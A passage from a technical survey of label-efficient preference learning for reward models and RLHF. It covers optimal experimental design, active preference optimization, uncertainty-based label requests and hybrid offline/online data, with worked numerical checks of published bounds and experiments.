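A design gives each pair $z$ in the pool a share $p_z$ of the labels. Let $V(p) = \sum_z p_z\,zz^\top$. With $n$ labels and small gaps, the estimated gap of pair $z$ has variance about $4v(z)/n$, where $v(z) = z^\top V(p)^{-1}z$.

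A D-optimal design maximizes $\log\det V(p)$, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest $v(z)$ in the pool, and therefore the variance for the worst-estimated pair. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the pairs span the feature space, the two criteria have the same solutions, and the largest $v(z)$ at the optimum equals $d$.

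In the proof, the average of $v(z)$ over pairs, weighted by the design's shares, is the trace of $V(p)^{-1}V(p)$. This is $d$ for every design, so the maximum of $v(z)$ is at least $d$. The value $v(z)$ is also the derivative of $\log\det V(p)$ with respect to $p_z$, so if some pair had a value above $d$, moving some labels to it would raise the determinant. A D-optimal design already maximizes the determinant, so no pair has a value above $d$ under that design.

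For example, a pool of 100 pairs might contain 99 with feature difference $(1,0)$ and one with $(0,1)$.

| | Uniform allocation | Optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for the rare pair | 1% | 50% |
| $v(z)$ for the common pairs | 1.01 | 2 |
| $v(z)$ for the rare pair | 100 | 2 |
| $\det V(p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Labels for a standard error of at most 0.1 on every pair | 40,000 | 800 |

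Adding a million other pairs with feature differences of length at most 1 would not change the optimal allocation, because none would have a value above 2.

The fiftyfold saving applies only to the rare pair. The average of $v(z)$ over the pool is 2 under both allocations, so this design does not help a team that cares about average error on similar prompts. A design that minimizes the average would give the rare pair about 9% of the labels and reduce the average to 1.2.

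### Designs computed before any labels

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to questions with $K$ answers that a person ranks all at once. A ranking provides information about every pair of answers, so the design assigns shares to whole questions. If the columns of $A_i$ are the feature differences between the answers to question $i$, then $\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top V^{-1}A_i)$ replaces $v(z)$, and the smallest maximum over questions that any design can achieve is again $d$. Some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ questions, however large the pool.

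Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm, Dope, computes the design, draws questions from it and fits the reward after collecting all the answers. For simpler feedback, in which people give each answer a noisy score, they prove that the total squared error on the worst question is of order $d^2/n$. The same proof gives a weaker bound of $dL/n$ for uniform sampling in an example where only one of $L$ questions provides information about a feature. With $d = 3$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the bounds are $9/n$ and $3{,}000/n$. The second is only an upper bound, but uniform sampling does select the question about that feature just once in a thousand draws on average.

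The limit on the number of questions in the design is 55 for $d = 10$ but about 8.4 million for $d = 4{,}096$, which is larger than any realistic pool. Rounding the shares up to whole labels can add one label per question, so small designs need low-dimensional features.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply the same idea to pairs of responses. Their method, ODPO, works as follows:

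1. Compute the features of every response in the pool.
2. Approximate the optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves weight to the pair with the largest $v(z)$.
3. Have each selected pair labelled in proportion to its share.
4. Fit the reward once and choose the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

Scheid and colleagues measure the reward lost on the worst prompt. The design keeps the width of every pair at about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the estimate's error, measured in the matching norm, is of order $\sqrt d$. Multiplying the two gives a loss of order $d/\sqrt n$, so order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough for a loss of $\varepsilon$. They also prove a matching lower bound, up to constants and logarithms. They assume that the features and the reward weights have length at most 1, so rewards differ by at most 2 and $\kappa$ is below 10. Ignoring the slopes therefore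 does little harm.

In sequential problems, a learner cannot pick feature vectors from a list, because it first has to find policies that produce the corresponding trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore explore the environment to collect trajectories that will be informative about the unknown reward, and ask for labels only after this exploration ends.

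### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose each comparison after seeing the earlier labels. In round $t$, their algorithm, APO, does the following:

1. Fit $\hat\theta_t$ to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the estimated information matrix $H_t = \sum_{s<t}\sigma'(\langle\hat\theta_t,z_s\rangle)\,z_sz_s^\top$, plus a small multiple of the identity.
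3. Search all prompts and pairs for the largest width $\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}}$, and request a label for that pair.

After $T$ labels, the algorithm averages the estimates from all rounds and chooses the highest-scoring response to each prompt. If $\theta^*$ has length at most $S$, the reward lost on the worst prompt is of order $S^{3/2}d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on always labelling the widest pair. The loss on a prompt is at most the error in the estimated gap for one pair, which is at most the average over rounds of that pair's width times the error of $\hat\theta_t$. The pair labelled in each round is at least as wide as this pair, and the elliptical potential argument bounds the sum of the labelled widths.

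The number of labels needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\kappa$, rather than with $\kappa^2$ as in earlier linear algorithms. Das and colleagues believe this dependence on $\kappa$ is unavoidable when loss is measured in reward rather than win probability. But GINOP's later regret bound is also measured in reward, and $\kappa$ appears only in its lower-order term, so measuring loss in reward does not by itself make the dependence necessary.

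For language models, Das and colleagues replace $H_t$ with the unweighted sum of $z_sz_s^\top$, which takes less computation to update, and request labels in batches. Since the features are fixed, the choice of pairs then doesn't depend on the labels. The practical version of APO is therefore a static design built greedily, and a team could compute the whole list of queries before collecting any labels.

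In the first experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review completions for GPT-2. A reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000 pairs that APO chose predicted preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. The policy trained with 10% of the pairs, also chosen by APO, beat the policy trained with a random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

APO beat random selection by the same margin on Anthropic's dialogue data, with the model gemma-2b and 2,000 labels per method. But Das and colleagues had built that training pool to favour careful selection, by including 4,500 pairs, out of 8,000, with a reward difference between −1 and 1. Both experiments compare APO only with random selection, so they show that a design helps, but not whether adaptivity does.

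### A decisive prompt that random sampling misses

Das and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling of prompts can leave a constant error. Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the better and worse response is $(1,0)$ for $N-1$ prompts and $(-\frac12,\frac{\sqrt3}2)$ for the remaining one. The true parameter is $\theta^* = \alpha(\frac12,\frac{\sqrt3}2)$ with $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so the reward gap is $\log(N-1)$ for every prompt.

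With $N = 10{,}000$ and 1,000 labels, there is an 82% chance that the learner never samples the rare prompt and that the better response wins every comparison. The maximum likelihood estimate of length at most $\alpha$ is then $(\alpha,0)$. It predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ for the rare prompt, so the learner chooses the worse response and loses about 9.2 in reward.

APO's theorem gives no useful guarantee here. The reward range makes $\kappa$ about 100 million, and the bound stays above the largest possible loss until $T$ is far larger than $\kappa$. By then, random sampling would have labelled the rare prompt more than 10,000 times. The algorithm still handles the example easily because it labels both directions within two rounds. If the better response wins both times, the maximum likelihood estimate equals $\theta^*$.

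The failure also occurs with a smaller reward range. With $\alpha = 2$, every gap is 1 and $\kappa$ is about 10. The common prompts then determine only the first coordinate, which is 1. A learner that uses a small penalty to choose among equally good fits sets the second coordinate to zero, predicts a gap of −0.5 for the rare prompt and loses 1. This happens whenever random sampling misses the rare prompt, and the probability of missing it with 1,000 labels is about 90%.

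The example requires fewer labels than prompts and a direction of $\theta^*$ that only one rare prompt reveals. Das and colleagues call the case with more labels than prompts trivial, because the learner can then label every prompt. The loss must also be measured on the worst prompt, since the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is below 0.001 even in the original version. A static G-optimal design would give the rare prompt half the labels, so the example is evidence against random sampling but not evidence for adaptive querying.

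### A design that removes the coverage term

Kim and colleagues' on-policy bound requires a first batch larger than the coverage coefficient $C$. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, they also remove this requirement with what they call a preferential G-optimal design.

Since labels compare only responses to the same prompt, the construction centres the features prompt by prompt:

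1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimizes the worst-case $v$ of the features after subtracting their mean. The optimal value is again $d$.
2. Subtract that mean from the features of every response to the prompt.
3. Compute a G-optimal design for the centred features over all prompts and responses together, and keep only its distribution over prompts.
4. Draw prompts from this distribution, and for each one draw two responses from the distribution found in step 1.

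The worst-case value for the combined design is at most $d^2$. It is an open question whether a better choice of prompts can reduce this to order $d$.

Training takes two rounds of DPO. In each round, half the pairs come from the design and half from the current policy on ordinary prompts. In the first round, the design's pairs make the estimate accurate enough in every direction for the next policy to cover the optimal one. The second round's on-policy pairs then reduce the error on the responses that the optimal policy favours. With $\beta$ about $1/B$, on the order of $dB^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the parameter error weighted by the feature covariance of the optimal policy. The gap in $J_\beta$ is about $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, so the number of labels is of order $d/\beta$ divided by the gap. This is the fast rate that KL regularization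 gives, with no coverage coefficient.

The guarantee still requires many labels when the dimension is large. The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/d$, so its guarantee applies only from about $d^3B^2$ labels upward. Ignoring constants, with $B = 5$ that is 25,000 labels for $d = 10$ and more than a trillion for $d = 4{,}096$.

The design also needs the features of the available responses to every prompt, because step 1 solves a separate problem for each prompt and step 3 uses all the results. Kim and colleagues leave open whether some structure in the features could remove this requirement. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so a team would have to generate a limited set of candidates and restrict the design to them. However, the coverage term disappears only because the learner may have any response labelled, however rarely the reference policy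 produces it, and a design restricted to sampled candidates cannot select a good response that was never generated.

### Labelling the pairs whose order is still uncertain

D-optimal and G-optimal designs use only the widths of confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide interval does not matter if it lies entirely above or below zero, because the learner already knows which response is better. They start from a pool with one pair per prompt and ask how many labels it takes to order every pair correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$.

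Suppose that a design gives pair $z$ the share $p_z$ of $n$ labels, and let $H(p) = \sum_z p_z\,\sigma'(\langle\theta^*,z\rangle)\,zz^\top$. The standard error of the estimated gap of $z$ is about $\sqrt{z^\top H(p)^{-1}z/n}$. To settle the order, it has to be smaller than the gap itself, up to a constant and logarithms. The number of labels for the whole pool is therefore governed by

$$\rho^* = \min_p\,\max_z\,\frac{z^\top H(p)^{-1}z}{\langle\theta^*,z\rangle^2}.$$

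The denominator is what distinguishes this criterion from G-optimality. It is also why the best design depends on the unknown rewards, so the learner has to approach it in stages. After a warm-up with a G-optimal design, each stage does the following:

1. Compute a design for the pairs that are still undecided, using the current estimate.
2. Collect the labels and refit.
3. Drop every pair whose estimated gap exceeds the current precision, then halve the precision.

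After the last stage, the algorithm collects new labels for all the pairs selected in these stages and fits the final reward to the new labels only. The confidence bound in the proof replaces a factor of $d$ with the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used for fitting. Relabelling doubles the number of labels the stages require, which a static design would avoid.

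Up to logarithms, the total number of labels is of order $\rho^* + \kappa d^2$. The second term can be large. For 100 pairs with $d = 10$, gaps of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the warm-up formula gives about 3 million labels. Zhao and Jun used only $5d$ warm-up labels in their simulation (75 labels, with $d = 15$), so the experiment does not test the version with the guarantee.

They also prove a lower bound for every method that orders all pairs correctly with the required probability on every problem. If the true gaps are at most $R_{\max}$, such a method needs at least $8\sigma'(R_{\max})\rho^*\log(1/(2.4\delta))$ labels in expectation. The factor $8\sigma'(R_{\max})$ is 0.84 for gaps up to 2, 0.05 for gaps up to 5 and 0.0004 for gaps up to 10, so $\rho^*$ is close to optimal only for moderate gaps. For a single pair with a gap of 10, $\rho^*$ is about 220, although a few labels would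 be enough to show which response is better. The lower bound does not show that the $\kappa d^2$ term is necessary.

A simpler greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of $D_t(z) - |\langle\hat\theta_t,z\rangle|$, where $D_t(z)$ is the half-width of the pair's confidence interval. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2 scores −1, while a pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.8 scores 0.6, so the greedy rule labels the second pair, whereas APO would label the first. Zhao and Jun prove a label bound for the greedy rule only on one family of problems, with $d$ perpendicular feature differences, a gap of $\epsilon$ for one pair and gaps of 1 for the rest. On these problems the greedy rule needs order $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels, while APO's rule needs order $d/\epsilon^2$ because it keeps labelling all pairs about equally often.

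In experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on frozen features from Gemma 2 2B, with 50 labels per batch and 50 runs. The reward predicted held-out preferences better when the greedy rule chose the training pairs than when random selection, APO, D-optimal design or two other methods did. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which labels the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

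They also used the trained rewards to select the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two separate reward models scored the selected responses, and on average the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The staged algorithm was tested on synthetic data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. It confirmed the order of more pairs than any alternative at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, where a pair counts as confirmed if its estimated gap exceeds its estimated uncertainty. The algorithm optimizes something close to this count, so a test of how often it orders pairs correctly would be more convincing.

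### How much adaptivity adds to a good static design

In the worst case, adaptivity does not improve the known rate. The loss bounds for static ODPO and adaptive APO are both of order $d/\sqrt n$, with an extra factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ for APO. But adaptivity can help a lot on a particular problem. The table gives an example with ten perpendicular pairs whose feature differences have length 1. The static design gives each pair a tenth of the labels, while the ideal design allocates labels as if the gaps were known. The number of labels needed to order every pair is the table entry multiplied by constants and logarithms that are the same for all entries.

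| Reward gaps | Static design | Ideal design |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Nine are 1 and one is 0.1 | 4,010 | 447 |
| All ten are 0.1 | 4,010 | 4,010 |

Adaptivity saves labels only when the pairs differ in difficulty, and in examples of this kind it saves at most about a factor of $d$. An adaptive learner must also use some labels to find out which pairs are difficult.

Whether that saving matters depends on the goal. In the middle row, nearly all the labels go to a pair that would lose only 0.1 in reward if misranked. A team that accepts a loss of 0.1 on any prompt can ignore that pair, and the static design needs no more labels than in the first row. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just find the best one. But their bound grows without limit as the reward gap between two responses approaches zero, even though labellers hardly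 care which one ranks higher.

The reason to adapt the design is stronger when the reward range is large, because a static design may select pairs with large feature differences where one response turns out to be almost certain to win. A static design based on the initial features can also become outdated during training because, as Liu and colleagues note, teams usually train all of a reward model's parameters, not just its final layer.

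None of these reasons requires choosing new comparisons after every label. In Zhao and Jun's staged algorithm, the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/(smallest gap). If that gap is 0.1, six stages are enough.

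## Requesting labels only when the answer is uncertain

Experimental design picks pairs from a pool that exists before labelling starts. If prompts arrive one at a time, as they do from a chatbot's users, the learner must decide whether each new pair is worth labelling.

### Comparisons that earlier answers imply

Deciding whether to request a label is easiest when labels contain no errors, because the learner can skip every comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) analyses this case for $n$ items with known positions in $d$-dimensional space. Items rank higher the closer they are to an unknown reference point, which might represent one person's taste. Linear rewards are a special case of this model.

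The points equally far from two items form a hyperplane, so each answer places the reference point on one side of a hyperplane. Several answers confine that point to a region. A new comparison needs a label only if its hyperplane cuts through that region, since otherwise the whole region lies on one side.

The algorithm adds items in random order and compares each new item with all earlier ones. After $k$ items the region is usually small, and a new hyperplane cuts it with probability of order $d/k^2$. The next item brings $k$ new comparisons, so it needs order $d/k$ labels. The total for all $n$ items is order $d\log n$, averaged over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items can require at least $n-1$ labels.

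With $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, there are 499,500 pairs, while $d\log_2 n$ is about 100. The constants matter a little, because about $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ rankings are possible and each answer gives at most one bit, so every method needs at least about 168 labels on average. Sorting without knowing the positions would take about 8,500 labels.

Random selection needs far more labels. At least $d$ hyperplanes bound each ranking's region, and a random sample must include the comparison behind each of them to identify the ranking exactly. If the learner labels $m$ of the $N$ pairs, the sample includes them all with probability at most about $(m/N)^d$. For a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking at $d = 10$, the learner must label 93% of all pairs, or about 466,000.

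But this contrast applies only when the goal is the exact ranking. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if $m$ randomly chosen items are in the right order, any possible ranking that agrees with them misorders, on average, only a fraction of order $d/m^2$ of all pairs. Comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 random items would therefore be enough to order about 99.9% of all pairs correctly, ignoring constants, without choosing any comparisons adaptively.

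### What noise does to the count

If each label is wrong with probability at most $p < 1/2$, independently of the others, the learner can ask each necessary question $R$ times and take the majority answer. This raises the total number of labels to order $d\log^2 n/(1-2p)^2$. For 1,000 items and a 95% chance of the exact ranking, the theorem gives an $R$ of about 120 when the reward gap is 1 and about 10,300 when it is 0.1.

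Under the Bradley-Terry model, the necessary questions are also the noisiest. Once the region containing the reference point is small, any hyperplane that cuts it passes close to that point, so the two items nearly tie. If 1,000 items have rewards within a range of 2, neighbours in the ranking differ by about 0.002 on average. Resolving a gap of that size takes about 26 million labels per question, so recovering the exact ranking from such noisy preferences is impractical.

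Repeating a question does not help if a single labeller gives the same wrong answer every time. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak compare two items through third items that may rank between them, and accept an approximate ranking. They tested this on 100 sounds whose similarity people had rated. Using about 15% of the comparisons and a two-dimensional map of the sounds, their method produced rankings that disagreed with the ratings on 31% of pairs, compared with 23% for rankings taken directly from the map.

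### A threshold on uncertainty

Noisy labels never strictly imply the answer to a new comparison. Later algorithms therefore skip a pair when the data already determine its reward difference accurately enough. Wu and Sun do this for linear rewards in sequential problems. For each pair of trajectories, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw two reward functions at random around the current estimate, with more spread in directions that few labels cover.
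2. Compute how much they disagree about the reward difference between the two trajectories.
3. Average this disagreement over many draws, and request a label only if the average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_0$.

The draws are Gaussian, so the average is proportional to the pair's width $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$, where $z$ is the feature difference and $V$ is the matrix built from the labelled pairs. So the rule is equivalent to labelling pairs whose width exceeds some threshold $\Gamma$.

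Requesting labels only for pairs whose width is at least $\Gamma$ limits the number of labels, however long the stream is. By the elliptical potential argument from the regret proofs, the squared widths of all labelled pairs sum to order $d$, up to logarithms. Each labelled pair contributes at least $\Gamma^2$, so there can be only about $d/\Gamma^2$ of them. For the pairs it skips, the learner's estimate of the reward difference can be off by up to $\eta\Gamma$, where $\eta$ is the confidence radius, and only labels on other pairs can correct this error later.

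For trajectories of $H$ steps, and with $\gamma = \sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$ where $B$ bounds the length of the reward vector, the bounds of Wu and Sun are, up to logarithms,

$$\text{regret: } \varepsilon_0 T\sqrt d + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt T + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \text{labels: } \frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\varepsilon_0^2}.$$

The regret adds up the shortfalls of both policies in each round. The label bound is about 110 million for $d = 10$, $\kappa = 9.5$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, so only its dependence on $\varepsilon_0$ is informative. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose.

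### Regret against labels

Setting $\varepsilon_0 = T^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and $1/2$, gives regret of order $T^{1-a}$ and uses on the order of $T^{2a}$ labels. The table shows these rates for a million rounds, ignoring all other factors.

| $a$ | Regret | Labels | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

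No algorithm can improve on this tradeoff between regret and labels in the worst case, as Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. Suppose a response is worse than the best by $\Delta$ in one problem and better than all others by $\Delta$ in another. A learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ labels to tell the two problems apart. Without them, it will choose wrongly about half the time in at least one of the problems, so its regret there will be of order $\Delta T$. Setting $\Delta$ to a suitable multiple of $T^{-a}$ shows that a learner that guarantees regret of order $T^{1-a}$ must request order $T^{2a}$ labels.

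For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun sample the reward functions from a Bayesian posterior instead. They obtain the same tradeoff between regret and the number of labels, with regret averaged over the prior.

A much simpler learner achieves the same result by labeling every round up to round $T^{2a}$ and then requesting no more labels. A policy picked at random from those rounds has an expected gap of order $T^{-a}$, so using it for the rest of the stream gives regret of order $T^{1-a}$. Both learners need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels for an average gap of $\varepsilon$. On hard problems with a fixed distribution of prompts, the uncertainty threshold therefore gives no better rate than stopping at a fixed round.

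The threshold is more useful when the prompts change. If users start asking about a new subject, the new pairs have large widths, so labelling resumes. A learner that had stopped requesting labels would never find out that its policy is poor on that subject. The analysis by Sekhari and colleagues covers this case because it allows an adversary to choose the prompts.

### When the best response is clearly better

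Suppose every response is either optimal for its prompt or worse than the best one by at least $\Delta$. Once the learner's error is below $\Delta$, it always chooses an optimal response, so further labels cannot improve its choices.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) builds an algorithm called APPO on this idea. In each round, APPO draws one response at random as a baseline and picks the response with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over that baseline. If the pair's width is at most $\Gamma$, APPO uses both responses without requesting a label. The chosen response is then worse than the best by at most $2\eta\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is small enough that $2\eta\Gamma < \Delta$, this shortfall must be zero.

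Since $\eta$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, the threshold must be of order $\Delta/(\kappa\sqrt d)$. Substituting this into $d/\Gamma^2$ gives a bound of order $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta^2$ on the number of labels, and the total regret is bounded by order $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta$. The theorem's statement omits the factor $\kappa^2$, which follows from its proof. Neither bound grows with $T$. The table gives the label bound for $d = 10$ and rewards that differ by at most 2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

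| Smallest gap $\Delta$ | Win rate of the best response | Label bound | Share of a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 9,100 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 36,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 910,000 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 3.6 million | all |

APPO requires the value of $\Delta$ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search, but trying several values also uses labels, and a value that is too large can make the learner stop requesting labels while it still chooses wrongly. The regret also counts only the chosen response. A user who sees both responses gets a random one alongside it in every round, so the bound is meaningful only if users ignore the worse of the two.

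The proof of the label bound also has a gap. When a pair is uncertain, APPO redraws the chosen response from its current policy before requesting the label, but the proof assumes that the new pair is still uncertain. If the policy rarely produces the uncertain response, the uncertainty remains and keeps triggering requests. Labelling the original pair would fix this, and the same argument then gives both bounds.

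### Stopping without knowing the gap

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, does not require $\Delta$ as an input. It keeps all preference functions that fit the labels so far and lists every response to the new prompt that is best under at least one of them. If only one response is on the list, AURORA uses it without requesting a label. Otherwise it draws two responses from the list and requests a comparison.

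Only the analysis uses the gap $\Delta$. If a wrong response is still on the list, some plausible function ranks it at least as high as the best response, although the true difference is at least $\Delta$, so that function is wrong by at least $\Delta$ about this pair. The eluder dimension $d_E$ limits the number of labels on pairs with such large errors to about $b\,d_E/\Delta^2$, where $b$ is the confidence radius, of order $\log N$ for $N$ candidate functions. With $A$ responses to choose from, a random pair includes both of these responses with probability at least $1/A^2$, so the number of labels can be $A^2$ times larger.

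Drawing at random from the list is expensive if the problem turns out to be hard. AURORA therefore tracks an upper estimate of its regret, and once this reaches order $\sqrt T$ it switches to a rule that favours responses with high estimated rewards. Its final bounds, up to logarithms, are

$$\text{regret: } \min\Big(\sqrt{ATb},\ \frac{A^2b^2d_E}{\Delta}\Big), \qquad \text{labels: } \min\Big(T,\ \frac{A^3b^3d_E^2}{\Delta^2}\Big).$$

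This regret counts both responses, so bounding it gives a stronger guarantee than APPO's in that respect. But with $A = b = d_E = 10$ and a gap of 0.5, the bound on the number of labels is 400 million. The powers of $A$ make this bound useless for free-form text unless the learner first narrows the choice to a few candidates.

### Near-ties

A single prompt with two almost equally good answers makes $\Delta$ tiny for the whole problem. Sekhari and colleagues therefore prove a version that tolerates some near-ties. Let $T_\epsilon$ be the number of rounds in which the best response leads by at most $\epsilon$. The label bound becomes

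$$\min\Big(T,\ \min_{\epsilon>0}\Big\{\frac{T_\epsilon^2\,b}{A} + \frac{A^3b^3d_E^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}\Big).$$

This tolerance is small because $T_\epsilon$ is squared. When $A$ and $b$ are about equal, the bound no longer guarantees a saving once $T_\epsilon$ reaches $\sqrt T$. In a million rounds, that is 1,000 near-ties, or one prompt in a thousand. Near-ties are probably much more common, since many good answers differ only in wording.

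The bound may be pessimistic, but AURORA's rule does handle near-ties poorly. It keeps requesting labels as long as either of two answers could be the better one, even if the worse one is almost as good. APPO's definition of the gap excludes exact ties but not near-ties. The algorithm of Wu and Sun uses a threshold at a fixed precision, which does not depend on a gap, and stops requesting labels once the possible loss is small. Its label count grows like $1/\varepsilon_0^2$, so near-ties remove the extra saving from a large gap but do not make the learner request a label every round.

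### Half the labels on a language model

Ji and colleagues tested a practical variant, active DPO (ADPO), on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and about 62,000 labelled pairs. It uses the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards as its measure of confidence. If the difference is below 1.5, meaning that the model predicts the winner with less than 82% confidence, ADPO takes the human label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction. (One equation in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the text and the label counts agree with this version.)

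The scores below are averages over the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The last column leaves out TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Method | Human labels | All six | TruthfulQA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO, partway through training | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
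| ADPO, uncertain pairs only | 43,000 | 58.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |

ADPO scored 0.35 points higher than DPO trained on all the labels, while using about half as many. However, DPO had already made 96% of its total gain after 35,700 labels, without selecting which pairs to label. The version of ADPO that drops confident pairs, instead of labelling them with its own predictions, used more than 35,700 labels and scored slightly lower than DPO did at that point. Choosing uncertain pairs therefore brought no visible benefit, and ADPO's lead comes from training on its own predictions.

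ADPO's lead over DPO in the overall average comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and it trails DPO on the other five benchmarks combined. With a threshold of 1.0 and only 16,000 labels, its TruthfulQA score rose further to 48.4, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 20.4 from 27.9 before training.

The theory does not cover ADPO, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, because ADPO measures confidence by the size of the predicted reward difference instead of the width. If thousands of labels have established that two kinds of answer are equally good, the width is small and APPO would skip the pair, but ADPO would request another label. A model can also predict a large reward difference for an unfamiliar pair and be wrong. APPO would request a label for that pair, while ADPO would train on the wrong prediction.

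## Combining offline and online preference data

A learner that requests labels only on uncertain pairs can also use labels that someone else collected before it started. Old comparisons are often free, while each new one costs money. If the old labels already determine the reward in some directions of feature space, the new ones can go to the rest. (HyPO is not hybrid in this sense, because it adds new responses but no new labels.)

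### Covered and uncovered directions

Suppose a linear reward has ten perpendicular feature directions, the two responses in each comparison differ by 1 along exactly one of them, and all reward gaps are small. Estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 then takes 400 labels.

| Old labels | New labels for a standard error of 0.1 in every direction |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| 100 in each of eight directions | 3,200 |
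| 400 or more in each of eight directions | 800 |

An offline learner with the third dataset would have no information about two of the weights. A hybrid learner needs a fifth as many new labels as an online one, and a larger dataset in the same eight directions would not reduce that number further.

The regret proofs show the same effect. If direction $i$ has $m_i$ old labels and receives $T_i$ new ones, the elliptical potential argument gives

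$$\sum_t \log(1+w_t^2) = \sum_i \log\Big(1+\frac{T_i}{1+m_i}\Big),$$

where $w_t$ is the width of the pair labelled in round $t$. A direction with far more old labels than new ones adds almost nothing. If the old data miss $k$ of $d$ directions and cover the others this thoroughly, the sum is of order $k\log T$ instead of $d\log T$. For fixed $\kappa$, order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ new labels then suffice for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in plain reward, compared with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ from scratch.

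The first batch in two-stage sampling plays the same role as old data. A team that can still plan its first dataset can use experimental design to choose which pairs to label. But getting labels in directions that the initial data doesn't cover usually requires new responses. *OPRIDE* (2026) requests new labels only on trajectories from an existing dataset, and its error bound still depends on how well that dataset covers the optimal policy.

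### A precedent with numerical rewards

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, proved that combining offline and online data can beat using either alone in ordinary reinforcement learning with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Their coverage coefficient $C^*(\sigma)$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visit probability to that of the offline data, after excluding a fraction $\sigma$ of the optimal policy's visits. At $\sigma=0$ it is the usual single-policy coefficient, which is infinite if the offline data miss anything the optimal policy visits.

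The algorithm collects some new trajectories that imitate the old data and others that explore what the old data miss, then runs a pessimistic offline method on everything. For a gap of $\varepsilon$ and any $\sigma$, it is enough, up to logarithms, to have

$$\frac{H^3S\,C^*(\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ trajectories in total}, \qquad \frac{H^3SA\min(H\sigma,1)}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ of them new}.$$

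Pure online learning needs $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and pure offline learning needs $H^3S\,C^*(0)/\varepsilon^2$. If $A=100$, $H=10$ and the dataset misses 0.1% of the optimal policy's visits but has a coefficient of 2 on the rest, the online learner needs $100H^3S/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories and the offline learner has no guarantee. The hybrid learner needs $2H^3S/\varepsilon^2$, half old and half new. The numbers of old and new trajectories must also each exceed a polynomial in the problem's size, so the saving appears only for small $\varepsilon$.

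Unlike in the example with ten directions, an old trajectory can replace many new ones here because the old data come from a policy close to the optimal one. An online learner has to use most of its trajectories to rule out inferior actions. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier result that knowing the policy that generated the old data did not improve the worst case for online exploration. That result covers all datasets with a given single-policy coefficient, including those where ignoring a few visits doesn't help.

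### Hybrid preference optimization

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, extend XPO to use old comparisons. Their algorithm, HPO, does the following in each round:

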